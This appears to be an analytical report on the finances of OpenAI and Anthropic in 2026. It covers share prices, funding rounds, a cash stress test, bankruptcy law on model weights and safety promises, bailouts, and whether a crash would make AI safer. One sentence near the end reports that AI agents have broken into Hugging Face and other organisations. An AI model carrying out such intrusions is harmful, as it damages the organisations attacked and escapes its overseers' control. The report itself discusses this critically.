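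Anthropic's shares have had a daily price since November, so the next scandal will be easier to study. But a share price measures what investors expect, and customers may behave differently.

### Can customers and investors restrain a lab?

Campaigners who try to influence labs through money have some reason for optimism. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic within two weeks of the blacklisting, and one halved its contract. Stand-alone labs need outsiders' goodwill more than Google DeepMind does. Lawsuits can add to the pressure. According to Moran's report on the listing, a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If courts took such claims seriously, customers and lenders would have to consider them too.

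Others think that customers care far more about how good a model is. For example, Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter to the weaker models already mentioned, problems with data retention on Fable, and possibly the season. None of these is a scandal, although the retention problem concerns trust. Microsoft made a related point in court in March, warning that some government suppliers might find no alternative to Anthropic's products.

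The events of 2026 support the sceptics, since in each case revenue kept growing and investors kept putting in money. But labs were unusually well placed to withstand a scandal that year, because customers wanted more computing power than Anthropic could supply and investors were eager to buy. If several labs offered equally good models and had capacity to spare, an angry customer could easily switch to another lab.

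Campaigners also have to consider whether pressure on a lab will make it more or less careful. In March, investors wanted Anthropic to settle with the Pentagon, and customers cut their spending because Anthropic had refused to drop limits on surveillance and weapons. Both groups made it more expensive for Anthropic to keep those limits. Linthicum thought the export order might have the opposite effect and make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model. Customers and investors mostly want a lab to avoid trouble, and whether that makes it more careful depends on who is causing the trouble.

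Pressure would probably work best if it got a few large buyers to make a specific demand, for example that a lab let outsiders test its agents before selling them. Anthropic's five largest customers have far more influence over it than a million subscribers would. But some of those customers may be the cloud companies that own shares in Anthropic, and they would lose money if they carried out a threat to leave.

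## What has happened to the labs when markets fell?

OpenAI and Anthropic came out of the earlier shocks with more money than before. Autumn 2026 was harder on OpenAI. It set out to raise $30 billion in September and had probably received $11 billion to $15 billion by early December. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in the same falling market. If investors then put in nothing for two years and revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would still have plenty of money, but OpenAI would probably have run out.

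### The collapse of FTX

FTX, a crypto exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of Anthropic's first large investors. FTX and its sister trading firm paid $500 million for Anthropic shares, most of the money the lab raised in its early 2022 funding round. FTX went bankrupt that November.

FTX's bankruptcy estate, which sells the failed company's assets to repay creditors, was left with about 8 percent of Anthropic. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, and it sold the rest that summer for about $450 million. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, which bought about $500 million of the shares. The trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity also bought some. FTX's creditors got more than two and a half times what FTX had paid for the stake.

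Anthropic received none of this money, but it owed nothing either, because FTX had bought shares rather than lent it money. Anthropic did lose a backer that might have invested in later rounds, and it replaced FTX within months with Google and then Amazon. The timing helped a lot, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and investors were soon looking for AI companies to fund. The episode is therefore good evidence that a lab can survive the failure of one shareholder, but we can't infer much from it about how a lab would fare if investors lost faith in AI.

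### The fall in chip shares in January 2025

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million. Investors worried that labs would need far fewer chips than expected. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

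Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March at a valuation of $61.5 billion. At the end of that month OpenAI announced a record $40 billion round at $300 billion, nearly twice its valuation of the previous October. The round came two months after a panic about whether labs needed so many chips, yet about $18 billion of it was meant for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with SoftBank and Oracle, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record*.

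Cheaper training hurts chipmakers but can help labs, which may explain why the labs' funders weren't deterred. OpenAI also needed to convince only one large investor, since SoftBank promised $30 billion of the $40 billion. Stock-market investors were more cautious, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, had to cut the price of its IPO in the same month.

### Autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, closed at a record on October 6, 2026. Six weeks later it had lost more than a tenth of its value.

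| Date | Shares in general | The labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 5–6 | AI data-centre shares plunge | OpenAI receives the first part of its round |
| November 12 | Nvidia drops 7.6% in early trading as its chief executive leaves | |
| November 16 | The Nasdaq falls 2.5% | |
| November 19 | The Nasdaq and the S&P 500 each fall more than 2% | Anthropic lists at $83 and closes at $97.17 |
| November 20 | The Nasdaq falls 5.3% and the S&P 500 3.7% | |
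| November 23 | AI shares rally as Nvidia's chief executive returns | Anthropic misses the rally |
| November 24–25 | AI shares fall again | Anthropic falls as low as $73.85 |
| December 3 | | Anthropic reaches a record $122.18 |
| December 4 | Nvidia falls 8% and CoreWeave 12% | The press reports OpenAI's revenue shortfall |

Chip shares had been falling for longer. A chip-share index more than doubled between January and mid-June, then lost about 30 percent by November 16, based on figures in The Straits Times' *US stocks close sharply lower on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results* (2026). The first big drop of November came on the 5th and hit companies tied to data centres, according to Scripps News' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

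Investors' main worry was whether AI companies could ever earn enough to justify their infrastructure spending, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Then Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his private life that raised security concerns involving China. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, forecast revenue at the low end of its range and its shares fell 17 percent, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq fall as Nvidia CEO’s exit rattles AI stocks*. US consumer prices had also risen more than expected, so traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December.

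Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 29 percent since the end of October despite strong quarterly results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *AI rout continues as market exuberance fades* (2026) reported that Huang's return on November 23 lifted AI shares for about a day before the selling resumed.

### Anthropic's first two weeks on the market

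Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the roughly $2 trillion that some investors had expected. At $2 trillion, a share would have sold for about $111, so the 956 million new shares in the offering would have raised about $26 billion more.

The later price swings didn't affect the money Anthropic had already received. The shares opened at $111.50 and touched $115.10 on the first day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, then fell below the offer price on November 24. They closed that day at $81.91, according to Faridi (2026), *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. At the next day's low, they were 36 percent below their peak.

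After Anthropic's listing, the banks that ran it used their option to buy extra shares, which raised the total Anthropic collected from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* attributes the fall mostly to the general mood about AI, but also to news that Dario and Daniela Amodei had each sold more than $280 million of shares. The size of those sales matches the plan in the prospectus, so the siblings don't seem to have been reacting to the market. Another cause may have been that up to 315 million existing shares became free to trade on the first day, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*.

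The shares recovered just as quickly. Analysts at two brokers recommended them, and investors expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq-100 on December 18, which would oblige funds that track the index to buy. On December 3, two weeks after the listing, CNA put the company's value at $1.63 trillion. On the fully diluted basis used for the $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion figures, it was about $2.2 trillion, more than the optimists had hoped for.

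A fall like this is weak evidence about a company's long-term prospects. Facebook dropped below its offer price on its second day of trading in 2012, and SpaceX did so about a month after its June listing.

### OpenAI's unfinished round

In September, OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by November 6, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A few days later, CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, but in December the Financial Times still reported about $11 billion.

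OpenAI's funding round was still open at the start of December, and the company had given investors more time to join. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a financial adviser who told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". On December 4, OpenAI was still struggling to reach $20 billion, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

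"Struggling" is relative here, since even the reduced valuation is 47 percent above March's. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026. The $19 billion difference between $11 billion and the original target would cover only about five months of that shortfall.

The revenue shortfall is more worrying. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Consumers and businesses both increased their spending less than OpenAI had expected, largely because its newest model, GPT-6.2, was a disappointment after the popular GPT-6.

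OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026, according to Exame (2026). If annualized revenue starts at $50 billion in January and grows steadily, it would have to reach about $160 billion by December for the year's total to be $105 billion. Two months without growth is a bad start, though OpenAI has recovered quickly before, with annualized revenue growing by more than 70 percent in the third quarter alone.

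### Was it the market or OpenAI's own results?

OpenAI delayed its IPO before the market fell, so the fall can't have been the reason. The company had filed its paperwork in June and expected to list in 2026, but on September 11, more than three weeks before the Nasdaq peaked, Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Garfinkle wondered whether AI companies found it easier to discuss fears about the future than present problems, and OpenAI's losses were certainly a present problem. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported.

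The market probably explains most of the cut in OpenAI's valuation. Sentiment towards AI companies cooled in the month before the first $11 billion arrived, and investors lowered their expectations for Anthropic's listing at the same time, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Anthropic's expected valuation fell by a quarter. OpenAI's target fell by only about a tenth, or by a sixth if, as two investors said, it had first hoped for $1.5 trillion.

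But the market doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't fill the round at the lower price. Anthropic also lowered its hopes, then found buyers for more shares than it had planned to sell. Investors told the Financial Times that the two companies' valuations shouldn't be so close when OpenAI loses so much more money. OpenAI's slow sales since September also have little to do with the market, since people don't cancel ChatGPT when share prices fall.

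The comparison slightly favors Anthropic, because its buyers got shares they could sell the next day, while OpenAI's buyers have to wait for an IPO. Anthropic's listing may also have taken money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). If he was right, it is even harder to blame the market for OpenAI's trouble finding $20 billion.

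By December 4, bad news about OpenAI was affecting the market. The report of its shortfall helped push down its suppliers' shares, although Nvidia was also suffering from Huang's appearance before a Senate committee the day before. Investors had started to treat OpenAI and Anthropic as different risks, and Anthropic's shares barely moved.

### How does a fall in share prices reach a lab?

**A listed rival gives investors a public price for comparison.** Before November, an investor who wanted shares in a stand-alone American frontier lab had to accept the price the lab negotiated. Now the investor can look up Anthropic's price and ask why OpenAI should cost more. The table divides Anthropic's fully diluted valuation by its annualised revenue of $68 billion, then applies that multiple to OpenAI's $50 billion.

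| Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's valuation | Multiple of revenue | OpenAI at that multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $73.85 (November 25) | $1.33 trillion | 20 | $0.98 trillion |
| $83 (the offer price) | $1.5 trillion | 22 | $1.10 trillion |
| $122.18 (December 3) | $2.2 trillion | 32 | $1.62 trillion |

OpenAI was seeking a valuation of 25 times its revenue. That looked expensive in late November, when Anthropic was cheaper, growing faster and losing less. By December 3 it looked cheap next to Anthropic, but OpenAI still hadn't filled the round, which is further evidence that investors' doubts were about OpenAI itself. Those doubts could also affect the IPO, because some investors think OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*.

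**Staff shares lose value.** To give a new researcher $400,000 in shares, a lab needs about 3,500 shares at $115 each but 5,400 at $74, which dilutes the other owners more. Staff who already hold shares may sell quickly if they fear a further fall, which lowers the price again. Up to 303 million more Anthropic shares, worth $37 billion at the record price, become free to trade on December 15. OpenAI's staff can't yet sell on a public market because the company hasn't listed.

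**Suppliers' shares fall.** A company like CoreWeave needs outside money to build data centres. After a 12 percent fall in its share price, it has to sell almost 14 percent more shares to raise the same sum. It may build less, which would leave the labs with less computing capacity. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at StoneX, told Reuters that a slowdown in data-centre building could hold back Anthropic's development and revenue. Nvidia is much less vulnerable because it can invest out of its profits.

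**Borrowing becomes more expensive.** Banks and bond investors had already become more reluctant to lend that autumn, and the expected rise in official interest rates would add to borrowing costs. An extra quarter of a percentage point on $100 billion of new debt is $250 million a year in interest. This would affect OpenAI more than Anthropic, because OpenAI plans to borrow more and still has no credit rating.

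All of these channels affect a lab slowly when it has plenty of cash. In autumn 2026 they changed how much the labs could raise and at what price, but neither lab was in danger of missing a payment.

### A stress test: two years without investors

A longer shock would be more dangerous. Suppose that neither lab can raise money by selling shares for two years from October 1, 2026, beyond what had arrived by early December. Suppose also that revenue doesn't grow and both labs pay for all the compute they have promised to buy.

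| Assumption, in $ billions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money at the start | 249 | 141 |
| Revenue per year | 68 | 50 |
| Compute bills | 70 in the first year, then 116 a year | 750 by the end of 2030, rising steadily |
| Other costs per year | 23 | 23 |
| New loans | None | None |

Anthropic's $249 billion is the roughly $237 billion it had after its November share sales plus about $12 billion for the banks' extra shares. OpenAI's $141 billion is the $130 billion on its balance sheet plus the first $11 billion of the autumn round. The test assumes that OpenAI can spend all of it.

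OpenAI doesn't publish a breakdown of its costs, so the $23 billion is Anthropic's figure. The test also assumes that OpenAI starts out burning $45 billion a year, its forecast for 2026. With revenue of $50 billion, its compute bills would start at about $72 billion a year and have to rise by about $49 billion each year to total $750 billion by the end of 2030.

| Money left, in $ billions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
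| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 | 249 | 141 |
| October 2027 | 224 | 71 |
| October 2028 | 153 | −47 |

Anthropic gets through the two years easily and runs out of money in late 2030. It could pay two years of bills with no revenue, but it would have almost nothing left for the third. OpenAI runs out in spring 2028, after about 20 months.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Anthropic's money lasts | OpenAI's money lasts |
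| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 months | 20 months |
| Revenue is 20% lower | 42 months | 18 months |
| The lab starts with 20% less money | 41 months | 17 months |
| Compute bills are the same every year until the end of 2030 | 50 months | 11 months |
| Compute bills never rise above their starting level | About 10 years | 38 months |

How long OpenAI's money lasts depends mostly on the timing of its compute bills. It lasts anywhere from 11 months to more than three years, depending on how fast the bills rise, while a 20 percent fall in revenue shortens that by only about two months. Postponing bills would help Anthropic even more, but about 80 percent of its commitments appear to be binding, so it probably can't postpone many, and its revenue is the more useful figure to watch.

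The test leaves out several things that would change the results. Anthropic's planned extra purchases of Google-designed chips would bring its date forward by about a year, and it will also have to pay some tax on employees' shares. SoftBank's $10 billion instalment, due on October 1, would give OpenAI about one more month if the $130 billion doesn't already include it. The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation* reported that OpenAI had an undrawn credit line of $4.7 billion in the spring, which would add about two weeks.

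Amazon's promised money matters more. Of the $50 billion it agreed to invest in OpenAI, $35 billion depends on an IPO or on OpenAI reaching artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. That $35 billion and the last $9 billion of the autumn round would together cover almost all of the $47 billion shortfall. Postponing the IPO has therefore delayed more money than OpenAI hoped to raise in the whole round. If the market were too weak for an IPO, OpenAI might not get that money just when it needed it.

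If OpenAI ran short of cash, it would cut costs and ask its suppliers for more time before the money ran out. Microsoft and Oracle would have good reason to agree, because a customer that pays late is worth more to them than a bankrupt one. But Oracle would find it much harder to wait than Microsoft, because it has to pay its own lenders on time.

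## Would a long shortage of money make AI development safer?

A long shortage of money would probably slow AI development, because better models usually take more computing power to train. Whether it would also make AI safer depends on how governments used the extra time and on who ended up with any failed labs' staff, models and computers. When smaller AI developers ran short of money in 2024, most of them passed staff and technology to richer companies, which carried on with similar work.

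### What does a lab do when money runs short?

The table lists a lab's options roughly in the order it would try them. OpenAI isn't about to run out of cash, but it has already tried mild versions of several of these options.

| Step | Main drawback | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut research and staff | The next model comes later | Stability AI cut about a tenth of its staff in April 2024 |
| Renegotiate contracts | Suppliers have to agree | Stability AI's suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt |
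| Raise prices or show ads | Customers can switch | OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in 2026 |
| Sell shares cheaply | Existing owners keep less of the company | OpenAI lowered its target valuation in autumn 2026 |
| Merge, or sell staff and technology | The lab loses its independence | Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and xAI |
| Ask the government for help | Politicians may refuse, or want control | OpenAI called for federal loan guarantees in 2025 |
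| File for bankruptcy | A court and the creditors gain power over the main decisions | Builder.ai in June 2025 |

Long compute contracts limit how much a lab can save by cutting other spending. Anthropic's compute commitments for the year from October 2026 are about three times its other operating costs, and it would still owe them if it dismissed half its staff. A lab in its position would therefore have to talk to its suppliers early.

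### What happened to the labs that ran short?

Inflection made a chatbot called Pi and raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but Pi earned little. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors. Britain's competition authority decided the deal counted as a merger but cleared it that September.

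Amazon reached a similar agreement in June 2024 with Adept, which was building AI agents for office work. Adept had raised more than $400 million, but said that fundraising would have taken up much of its attention if it had kept training its own models. In August, Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, hired some of its researchers, and licensed its models in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its chatbots running but largely stopped training big models of its own.

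Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, stayed independent. It reportedly lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024 on revenue of less than $5 million. In June, new investors put in about $80 million. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from another $300 million of future payments, presumably because they expected to recover very little if it went bankrupt.

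No one rescued Builder.ai, a British company that sold AI tools for making apps and was once worth about $1.5 billion. It had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300 percent, and its creditors seized most of the cash in its bank accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). It filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 rather than trying to reorganise.

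Several of these companies gave up their ambitions when they ran short of money, but their researchers stayed in the field. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's work on Gemini, and Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. But this happened during a boom, when Microsoft, Amazon and Google were competing for researchers. In a general shortage there would be fewer buyers, and they would pay less.

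### Could creditors sell a lab's models?

A bankrupt lab could probably sell its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, to pay its creditors. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that US law lets a bankrupt company sell assets "free and clear" of earlier claims under certain conditions. A bankrupt company can also reject burdensome contracts, which would turn Anthropic's unpaid compute commitments into claims that compete with those of other creditors. Suppliers know this, so even the threat of bankruptcy would help a lab renegotiate.

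Lawyers have little experience with bankruptcies involving AI assets. Morgan Lewis found virtually no such cases, and Builder.ai's case was mainly about alleged fraud and exaggerated technology.

A buyer of a bankrupt AI lab might get the weights but lack the right to some of the material it needs to develop them further. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026) point out that a bankrupt company often controls only its own adjustments to an AI model, not the underlying system. This is less of a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, which trained their own main models, but they also use data and software that belong to others. Morgan Lewis reports that courts in several regions, including those that cover Delaware and California, may stop a bankrupt company from keeping a non-exclusive licence without the licensor's consent.

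Customer data would be harder to sell than weights. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* warns that selling such data for training a language model quickly runs into privacy law.

Baker Donelson, another law firm, thinks a company licensed to use a lab's secret model weights can probably keep using them even if the lab goes bankrupt and rejects the licence. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032, so Microsoft might be able to keep using them if OpenAI went bankrupt.

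Weights, whose value depends largely on secrecy, would also be easier to steal during a bankruptcy. Bidders would want to test them, and the people who guard them might be looking for other jobs.

### Would the buyer have to keep the lab's safety promises?

No published legal analysis seems to address whether a company that bought a frontier lab's model weights in bankruptcy would have to follow the lab's safety policy. Under ordinary bankruptcy rules, it probably wouldn't in most cases. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, is a promise by Anthropic, and a company that bought only the weights wouldn't automatically take it on.

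The special shares that protect the labs' missions are also weak in bankruptcy. If Anthropic reorganised under Chapter 11, the court could approve a plan that cancelled all the old shares, including the one that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors. The OpenAI Foundation normally has to approve a sale of OpenAI's main assets, but a bankruptcy court can usually approve a sale without a shareholder vote. US bankruptcy law has special protections for nonprofits' property, but these probably wouldn't apply to OpenAI's business, which is a for-profit company.

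A judge could still take the buyer's character into account, because courts look for the "highest or otherwise best" offer. The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe is an encouraging precedent. Many states objected to a sale of customers' genetic data. The winning bidder, a nonprofit led by co-founder Anne Wojcicki, paid $305 million and promised to keep the company's privacy policies. But Congress had already written bankruptcy rules to protect privacy promises, and there are no such rules for AI safety promises.

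National-security law could stop some buyers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies and assets, and the president can block them, even in a bankruptcy. When the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it with the committee's approval, while an American company bought the military business. The government can also restrict exports of models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

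None of these powers is designed to stop a careless American buyer. Competition law might stop a very large buyer, but a company can defend a merger by showing that the target would otherwise fail and that no buyer less harmful to competition exists. This defence would be easiest to make in a long shortage, when Google or Microsoft might be the only bidder.

### Would the government rescue a lab?

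OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that the government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres, then withdrew the remark. Sam Altman said that if OpenAI's bets were wrong, "The market, not the government, will deal with it", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that other labs would take the place of one that failed.

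OpenAI had nevertheless written to the White House asking for grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees to expand the country's industrial capacity, The Decoder reported. Such support could go to factories and power suppliers rather than to OpenAI, so the letter doesn't directly contradict Altman. But OpenAI would benefit if the government took on part of its suppliers' risk.

In summer 2026 the debate moved to public ownership. OpenAI was discussing a 5 percent government stake, worth almost $43 billion at the company's valuation then, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Altman wanted every large American developer to put 5 percent into a fund that would share the gains with citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to take half the shares of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax, which would give the government votes and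 board seats.

SAN compared the talks with the rescues of General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG in the late 2000s. The government took shares in those companies because they were failing, whereas OpenAI offered a stake while private investors still wanted to buy. The offer is therefore not a bailout, but The Decoder notes that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a reason to spend public money to protect them if the company later got into trouble.

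Critics on the left and the right oppose a bailout. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urge Democrats to refuse to rescue the industry. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, wants policymakers to prepare before a crash to resist demands for a bailout. On the right, The Blaze's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026) argues that a public stake would be used to justify every later subsidy and bailout.

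The talks about a stake had produced no terms when these reports appeared, and their status in late 2026 is unclear. Opponents would find it harder to hold their position in a recession, especially a deep one. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Krugman writes that a burst AI bubble would "almost surely" cause a recession, but that its depth is highly uncertain.

A rescue could improve safety if the government attached conditions. In 2009 the US government made General Motors replace its chief executive before giving the company more money, so it could presumably make a lab accept outside testing. But a government that owned shares would profit from faster sales, and it might be slower to regulate a company whose failure would cost taxpayers money.

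### Why might a shortage help?

The simplest argument is that labs would have less computing power. A commenter on a newsletter by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued that a crash could slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because so much of AI's progress comes from rapid growth in computing power. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* also predicts that a crash would delay the most advanced AI beyond the dates in most forecasts, which don't allow for a fall in investment.

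This argument depends on the shortage lasting longer than the chips. Labs and cloud companies would keep the computers they already had, so researchers could still do a great deal for the first few years. According to Transformer, builders expect AI data centres to have a useful life of perhaps three to five years, whereas the railways and cable ducts left over from earlier bubbles lasted for decades. If investment stayed low after those first few years, the slowdown would be much larger.

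In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt (2025), who campaigns against AI companies, thinks a crash would leave their executives short of money and distracted, while journalists and the public turned against them. Remmelt thinks campaigners could then win restrictions that a rich industry would have defeated.

That assumes labs lose political influence along with their money, which is doubtful. Lobbying costs very little compared with compute, so even a struggling lab could afford it, and Google and Meta would still have their advertising income. A shortage could also weaken safeguards. In the Pentagon dispute of 2026, a lab with less cash than Anthropic would have found it harder to keep its limits on surveillance and weapons.

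*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if today's language models turn out to be a dead end, researchers will have longer to work out how to control more powerful AI. A crash would signal a delay of this kind if investors left because models had stopped improving, but they might instead leave because models that were still improving cost more than customers would pay. Investors' complaints in autumn 2026 were mostly about cost and revenue, and a lab could run out of money for those reasons while its models kept getting more dangerous.

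### Why might it do harm?

**Labs might cut safety work first.** Safety tests delay sales and bring in little money, so a lab short of money may be tempted to cut them. There is no clear evidence that frontier labs do this, partly because none has been short of money for long. The closest examples come from other technology companies. Twitter dismissed most of its AI ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk's takeover left it with heavy debt, and Microsoft closed one of its ethics teams during layoffs a few months later. A shortage may make such cuts more likely, but OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI, in May 2024, when it could raise money easily.

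**A lab short of money might rush to earn revenue.** Hindustan Times reported that in December 2026, after falling behind its sales targets, OpenAI was preparing models for new markets such as cybersecurity and planning to show ads more widely. That summer, OpenAI had paused its largest training run after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). This is weak evidence of haste, because security models can also help defenders and OpenAI may have planned them before its sales slowed.

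If one lab lowered its safety standards because it was desperate for money, others could lower theirs too. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's safety framework, as updated in 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

**A poor lab has less to lose from an accident.** Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, owns $100 million and can earn an extra $20 million by releasing a model without further testing. The untested model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. If Larkfield had to pay for all the damage, its expected cost would be $100 million, so it would run the tests. But it can't pay more than it owns, so its expected cost is only $1 million, and it makes money on average by taking the risk.

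*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimated that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt several AI start-ups and leave victims with only part of their compensation, because the companies' assets were mostly intangible. Anthropic, which the paper considered a possible exception, could now pay that much from its IPO proceeds alone. If a shortage of money lasted long enough to use up its cash, the threat of a lawsuit would deter the company much less.

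**Cheap compute might go to less careful buyers.** In a comment on *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, Vladimir Nesov argued that a slowdown would mostly hurt cloud companies and make compute cheap, which might leave AI companies no worse off. He assumed that labs could cut their spending quickly, which was more reasonable in 2025 than after the huge contracts of 2026. Suppose Larkfield has agreed to pay $3 an hour for chips over the next four years, and the market price falls to $1. A new rival can then buy three times as much compute for the same money. A crash could therefore help newcomers with no contracts and no safety record, unless suppliers gave established labs a discount.

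**Control might pass to a few large companies or states.** Transformer expects rich survivors to buy compute for "cents on the dollar". Another commenter on the LessWrong essay predicted that a company such as Google would be able to choose among failed labs' researchers and half-built data centres. The 2024 cases support this, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the people they wanted within a few months of each other. Chinese labs with state support could also keep going while American investors held back. Whether this is bad depends on the new owner. Google has the money to be patient, but neither Google nor Microsoft has a body like Anthropic's trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors.

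### Would people still listen to warnings about AI?

In *Bubble Politics*, AI policy writer Leicht agrees with Remmelt that a crash would turn people against AI companies, but expects it to hurt safety policy. Leicht argues that experts gained their influence by correctly predicting fast progress. After a crash, politicians might conclude that the experts had been wrong about the dangers too. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, also warns that people would call safety advocates alarmists and lose their sense of urgency.

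Remmelt accepts much of this. He expects that after a crash the public will ridicule warnings about very powerful AI, and he wants campaigners to build alliances around harms that people already see, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. He and Leicht disagree mainly about whether the resulting rules would be useful. Remmelt would welcome almost anything that restrained the companies. Leicht fears populist rules that do little about catastrophic risks, while the largest developers keep using computing capacity that investors have already paid for.

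Leicht's worry was more justified when he wrote, soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. Since then, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face and several other organisations, and a fall in share prices wouldn't change that. But safety research could still lose funding. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, a gift worth roughly $100 billion at the IPO price. Only part of it would go to AI safety, but if the share price halved, so would the value of the gift.

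A shortage might also make it easier for the labs that survived to slow down. Anthropic's current policy doesn't commit it to pausing alone unless it has a significant lead, and it would be more likely to have one if OpenAI had to cut its research. Google would then be the main obstacle, because it can pay for Gemini out of its profits and would be under the least pressure to slow down.
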